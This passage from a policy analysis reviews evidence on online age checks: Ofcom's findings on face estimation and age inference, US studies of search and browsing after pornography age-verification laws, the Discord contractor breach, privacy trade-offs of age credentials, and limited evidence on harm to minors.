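Dating apps show that face estimation, when used carelessly, can fail to keep minors out. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers. Ofcom examined four services and found that several used face estimation without raising the threshold above 18, and two did not use liveness detection. The services have since begun to fix both faults.

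Ofcom has even stronger doubts about inferring age from behaviour, a method four social media services relied on. It compared the number of users these services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' figures were consistently lower, partly because Ofcom also counted people who were not logged in, but Ofcom thinks some services may have missed many children.

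Britain plans to ban under-16s from some social media in spring 2027, and Ofcom has told companies that age inference will not be good enough to support the ban. The House's Kids Online Safety Act would push large American platforms towards age inference.

### Search and browsing data from US states

American researchers have mostly studied state age-check laws for pornography sites through Google Trends, which tracks how often people in each state search for particular terms. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared states that passed such laws with a statistical composite of states that had not. The researchers chose their method in advance, which made it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

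Lang and colleagues found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51% and searches for the largest site that ignored the laws had risen by 48.1%. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, another account of the study, reports that searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. In a separate analysis for the Phoenix Center, a think tank, the economist George Ford found that VPN searches jumped 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

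These data show that people looked for alternatives, but not how many used them. Google Trends reports relative popularity, so a 48% rise for one site may involve fewer searches than a 51% fall for another. It also locates people by their internet address, so someone in Louisiana who uses a VPN to appear to be in New York is not counted in Louisiana's figures. Some of the apparent fall in interest may therefore come from people who kept watching.

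Ford goes further and argues that the laws would survive intermediate scrutiny only if they deterred more than 25 minors for every adult, assuming that adults' rights count as much as harm to minors. The Supreme Court required no such ratio when it upheld the Texas law. Search data could not measure the ratio because they don't show which searches came from minors.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided several of these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 Americans who had agreed to let a market research company track their devices. The records include visits made through a VPN. The researchers compared changes in states where Pornhub had restricted access with changes in states where it had not yet done so. They sorted every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites before the restrictions into four groups:

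| Hours | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Stayed on sites that never complied |
| 30 | Continued on complying sites, mainly through VPNs |
| 10 | Moved from complying sites to non-complying ones |
| 10 | Ended |

The study probably overstates how disruptive an ordinary age check would be. Pornhub blocked everyone in most of the states concerned, including adults willing to prove their age, so most of its users had to switch sites, use a VPN or stop. The researchers also could not see private browsing, which many people use for pornography.

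The panel contained only adults, so the evidence on minors is indirect, and Brown and colleagues call it inconclusive. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may resemble them. But use fell more on computers in households with children than in those without, which could mean that some children stopped.

Checking users' ages on their devices could make VPNs less useful for evasion, but it would do nothing about sites that ignore the age signal. Those sites already accounted for half the time people spent on the top 25 sites.

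### The Discord breach

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed a security incident involving 5CA, a customer service contractor. The incident may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, according to a dating company's submission that Ofcom cites. 5CA used these photographs to review appeals about users' ages.

The exposed images came from appeals, which many companies offer to people whose age the first check gets wrong. A service can promise to delete every selfie within minutes and still accumulate many passport images in its customer support system. In the example above, a threshold of 25 sends 151,000 adults to a second check, and many of them would probably submit a document. A stricter threshold therefore protects more teenagers but puts more adults' documents at risk.

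AVPA, the trade group for age-check companies, told Ofcom about a well-publicised breach at a customer service contractor, apparently the same one. AVPA said the system was not designed for sensitive data and that keeping less of it would have reduced the damage. Services differ widely in how long they keep such data. One pornography site's contractor holds face images and identity documents for up to an hour, while one social media service generally keeps its data for 72 hours but sometimes for up to 30 days. Neither version of the federal app store bill sets a deadline for deleting the data.

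Many people are unwilling to risk giving websites their personal information to prove their age. In an Ofcom survey of people who had stopped visiting pornography sites because of concerns about proving their age, 75% worried that the sites would not protect their information. One participant in another Ofcom study said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website".

### What an age band still reveals

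The best protection against a breach is not to collect the document. Two of the social media services Ofcom examined process the face scan entirely on the user's device and receive only a pass or fail, the time of the check and the method used. Several pornography sites receive only a pass or fail from their contractors. App store age signals and zero-knowledge proofs also keep names and birthdates from the app or website.

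An age band can still reveal a user's exact date of birth. Under Senator Lee's bill, an app that requests a girl's band every day would receive "13 to 15" until her 16th birthday and "16 to 17" from that day on. An app store could prevent this by updating everyone's band once a month, but some people would then wait weeks after turning 18 for access to adult services.

However private the proof of age is, a website can still see a visitor's IP address and cookies. If the visitor logs in, the site can also link the age band to everything else in the account. If the company that issued the credential has to approve each use, it may learn which sites the person visits. A well-designed zero-knowledge proof keeps the issuer from learning this because the phone creates the proof itself.

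Strong privacy can make cheating harder to detect. If a proof of age reveals nothing else about its owner, a website's operator can't easily tell that 20 teenagers are using the same adult's credential. Designers can tie the credential to one phone and require a fingerprint or face scan to unlock it, but a willing adult can still do that for a child.

Few people have chosen reusable digital credentials so far. Twelve of the 19 pornography sites that Ofcom examined offered a digital identity service, but these services accounted for only 2% of completed checks, compared with 68% for face estimation. One company dropped its digital identity option after a week because the process took too long and users gave up. A law that merely allows private credentials may therefore do little to protect privacy unless they become as quick to use as a selfie.

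### Adults who cannot prove their age

No source here gives the number of adults who tried to use a lawful service and couldn't because they had no acceptable proof of age. The closest figure is from Ofcom, which found that the services it covered judged, on average, 57.8% of people who completed a check to be over 18, or over the service's own threshold if that was higher. The rest included children, adults who looked young and people who later passed by another method, and Ofcom cannot tell how many were in each group.

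Appeals could reveal some of these mistakes, but only six of the 32 services gave Ofcom data on how many appeals users had won. Some services let users appeal only by repeating the same check. An adult whose face the software misjudges could therefore fail repeatedly without appearing in any statistics.

Other evidence suggests that adults are more likely to fail a face check if they are close to 18 or belong to a group for which the software is less accurate. Those who fail need a document or another record. A service can exclude fewer adults by offering several methods. All the pornography sites in Ofcom's sample did this, offering three on average. But someone without identity documents may also be unable to use methods based on bank accounts or credit cards, because people without documents often have trouble opening a bank account.

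Many other adults could prove their age but prefer not to. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults who used pornography said they had watched less since the British checks began. The figure does not distinguish between those who may have welcomed the change and those who may have given up lawful material to protect their privacy.

### Access, exposure and harm

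An age check can keep a child off one site without reducing the harmful material she sees elsewhere, and seeing less of it may or may not improve her health. There is much less evidence on whether checks reduce children's exposure to harmful material than on whether they block access to a site, and much less still on whether they improve children's health.

Ofcom's device tracking suggests that strong age checks deter many young children from the sites that use them. The evidence on whether children see less harmful content is mixed. In spring 2025, before the British duties began, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content online in the previous four weeks. In November and December the share was 73%, which Ofcom treats as little change. But the share who said they had seen something inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable fell from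 29% to 24%.

Neither change can be attributed to age checks, because the surveys had no comparison group and platforms also changed their moderation and recommendations. A platform that correctly identifies a user as 14 can still recommend harmful videos that its software has not flagged.

None of these studies measured whether age checks reduced depression, self-harm, sexual exploitation or any other harm to minors. Brown and colleagues state that their results do not show whether less pornography made anyone better off. eSafety's study, which will run for at least another year, may provide some evidence on social media. No study appears to have tested whether age checks reduce harm from companion chatbots, for which Congress is considering the strictest checks.
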